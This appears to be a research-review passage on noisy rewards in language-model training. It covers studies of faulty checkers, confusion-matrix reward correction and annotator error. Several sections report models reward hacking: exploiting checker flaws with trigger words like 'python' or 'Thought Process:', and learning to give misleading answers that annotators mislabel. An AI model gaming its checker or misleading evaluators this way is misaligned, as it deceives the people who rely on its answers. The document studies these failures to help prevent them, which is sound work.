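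To measure how human errors affect models that turn questions into database queries, researchers checked 600 examples from a widely used dataset and corrected the 372 that contained mistakes. They then trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, on each version. Accuracy was 5.7 to 12.1 per cent lower with the original examples. This is strong evidence that people's mistakes harm large models too. But there was no third version with the same number of random errors, so the results can't show how much of the harm comes from the pattern of the mistakes.

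Gupta and Joshi conclude that the two sides mostly studied different errors. The optimistic results came from random reversals, and the pessimistic ones from wrong answers that matched the model's own tendencies. That seems right, though random errors can also do harm. In the study by Lv and colleagues, a Llama model collapsed when 30 per cent of the rewards were reversed. In another study, with a fixed amount of training and a KL penalty, random errors lowered performance by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model.

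### Errors that a model can exploit

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random and systematic errors directly. They trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and built specific mistakes into an otherwise perfect checker. When the checker made no mistakes, both models improved from about 20 per cent correct to about 90 per cent.

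| Mistake in the checker | Result |
|---|---|
| Random errors | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Rejects right answers written in English | Much slower learning |
| Accepts answers close to the right one | Accuracy stops improving early |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Accuracy stops improving early |
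| Accepts anything containing "python" | Accuracy falls almost to zero |

Models can learn to avoid the errors of a checker that rejects correct answers, as one did by starting to answer in Chinese. Accepting wrong answers is more dangerous, because the model can then earn full reward without solving the problem. A checker that accepted approximate answers was accepting nearly every wrong answer by about step 50 of 500 in training, which left the model little to learn from.

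The two words had such different effects because they appeared in different kinds of answers. Answers that began with "Certainly" went on to give normal reasoning, while answers with "python" contained imitation computer code followed by a made-up result. Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the conditional advantage, which is how much better or worse than average the answers containing a trigger really are. A trigger that goes with bad answers leads to collapse if it is common at the start, but a rare one tends to die out before the model can exploit it.

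In another test, the checker accepted only half the original range of approximate answers, either those that were too high or those that were too low. This checker made fewer mistakes at the start than the original, yet training on it gave worse results. Its errors now pushed the model in one direction. This is the clearest controlled comparison of one-way and balanced errors, although it concerns arithmetic and not human judgement.

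In the invented example, misleading answers are common and worse than average, like those with "python", but they pass only 40 per cent of the time. Gupta and Joshi note that when a trigger in these experiments worked only half the time, the model didn't exploit it. A chatbot would probably learn to answer accurately wherever it could and to mislead mainly on the other questions.

Real checkers make both kinds of mistake. Gupta and Joshi collected error rates from earlier studies, and *J* follows from them:

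| Checker | Accepts wrong answers | Rejects right answers | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules, mathematics | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language model, same mathematics test | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B reward model | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |
| Weak AI judge, medical criteria | 10.3% | 6.8% | 0.83 |

These rates come from fixed sets of answers, and they can change as the model that writes the answers improves. In one study, a checker without reference answers accepted 32 per cent of wrong answers from a weak model and 83 per cent from a strong one. Once a model finds a mistake it can exploit, the checker's average error rate is a poor predictor of the outcome. Some AI judges approve answers just because they open as if reasoning will follow, and a model trained against such a judge ended up answering "Thought Process:" 94 per cent of the time.

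### Correcting the reward with a confusion matrix

If the confusion matrix is known, one can correct the reward itself, much as one corrects a classifier's loss. Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, showed how to choose new rewards so that their average equals the true reward. For a checker with two verdicts, the corrected reward is

corrected reward = (observed reward − *a*)/*J*

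With more than two labels, multiplying the inverse of the confusion matrix by the list of true rewards gives the corrected rewards. In the invented example, the true rewards are 1 for an accurate answer and 0 for the others, so the corrected rewards are the first column of the inverse: 1.146 for the label "accurate", −0.938 for "misleading" and 0.104 for "false". A misleading answer then receives 0.40 × 1.146 − 0.50 × 0.938 + 0.10 × 0.104 = 0 on average, because the penalty when annotators recognise it as misleading offsets the rewards when they mislabel it.

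The number of labels makes a large difference here:

| Kind of answer | Uncorrected | Corrected, two labels | Corrected, three labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Misleading, all | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| False | 0.05 | −0.34 | 0.00 |
| Misleading, subtle | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Misleading, clumsy | 0.10 | −0.26 | −0.63 |

If annotators can choose only "accurate" or "not accurate", the correction shifts and scales every reward in the same way, so it can't change which answer earns more, and misleading answers still earn more than false ones. With three labels, the correction removes this incentive, provided that every misleading answer has the same chance of passing as accurate. If some are subtle, those still earn 0.63, and the correction roughly doubles the gain from making a clumsy answer subtle, from 0.60 to about 1.25.

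The correction also makes rewards noisier. In the example, it roughly quadruples the variance of the reward for a misleading answer. Wang and colleagues prove that the number of samples needed grows at most in proportion to 1/det(*C*)², where det(*C*) is the determinant of the confusion matrix. The determinant is 0.34 here, so the factor is about 9. The determinant approaches zero when annotators can't tell two classes apart.

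The method worked well when the errors met its assumptions. On five Atari games, it raised the average score of a standard algorithm by 84.6 per cent when 10 per cent of the rewards were wrong, and by 80.8 per cent when 30 per cent were. Wang and colleagues also estimated the matrix by observing the reward for the same action in the same situation many times. This only works if errors vary from one observation to the next, so it can't detect a mistake that annotators make every time. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) extends the matrix to continuous rewards and to errors that change which behaviour is best.

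Results for language models are more modest. One corrected method that Gupta and Joshi describe needs only the rate at which the checker rejects right answers, which one can estimate by sending about a tenth of the rejected answers to a second checker. It raised accuracy from 20.4 to 31.2 per cent when errors depended on an answer's format, but by only 1.2 to 2.8 percentage points with real checkers. Zhu and Kang tried the same method on the wrong reference answers, and it brought no consistent improvement even with the true error rates. This is to be expected, because the errors fell on particular questions and an average rate can't identify those questions.

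### Whether more labels help

More labels from the same kind of annotator only bring the reward model's score for misleading answers closer to 0.40, when the correct score is 0.

A majority vote doesn't help when the same answers fool most people. With 25 annotators per answer, a subtly misleading answer that fools 70 per cent of people would receive an average reward of 0.98, and an accurate one almost 1. Going from one annotator to 25 would shrink the accurate answer's advantage from 0.22 to 0.02.

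Li and Cai show that supervisors' labels alone can't reveal whether a student is better or worse than its supervisor. They construct two situations in which the truth differs but each supervisor gives the same labels in both. The student is worse than its supervisor in one situation and better in the other. Telling them apart requires correct labels, though a small number can be enough. In their model, the number needed to choose between supervisors depends on how many supervisors there are and not on how complex the student is.

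Experiments with a partly trusted checker support the same conclusion. When Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty checker with a perfect one on every tenth training step, the models whose accuracy had stopped improving came close to the normal result. The model that had collapsed needed the perfect checker on every second step. In most cases the models kept using the trigger words but also learned to solve the problem.
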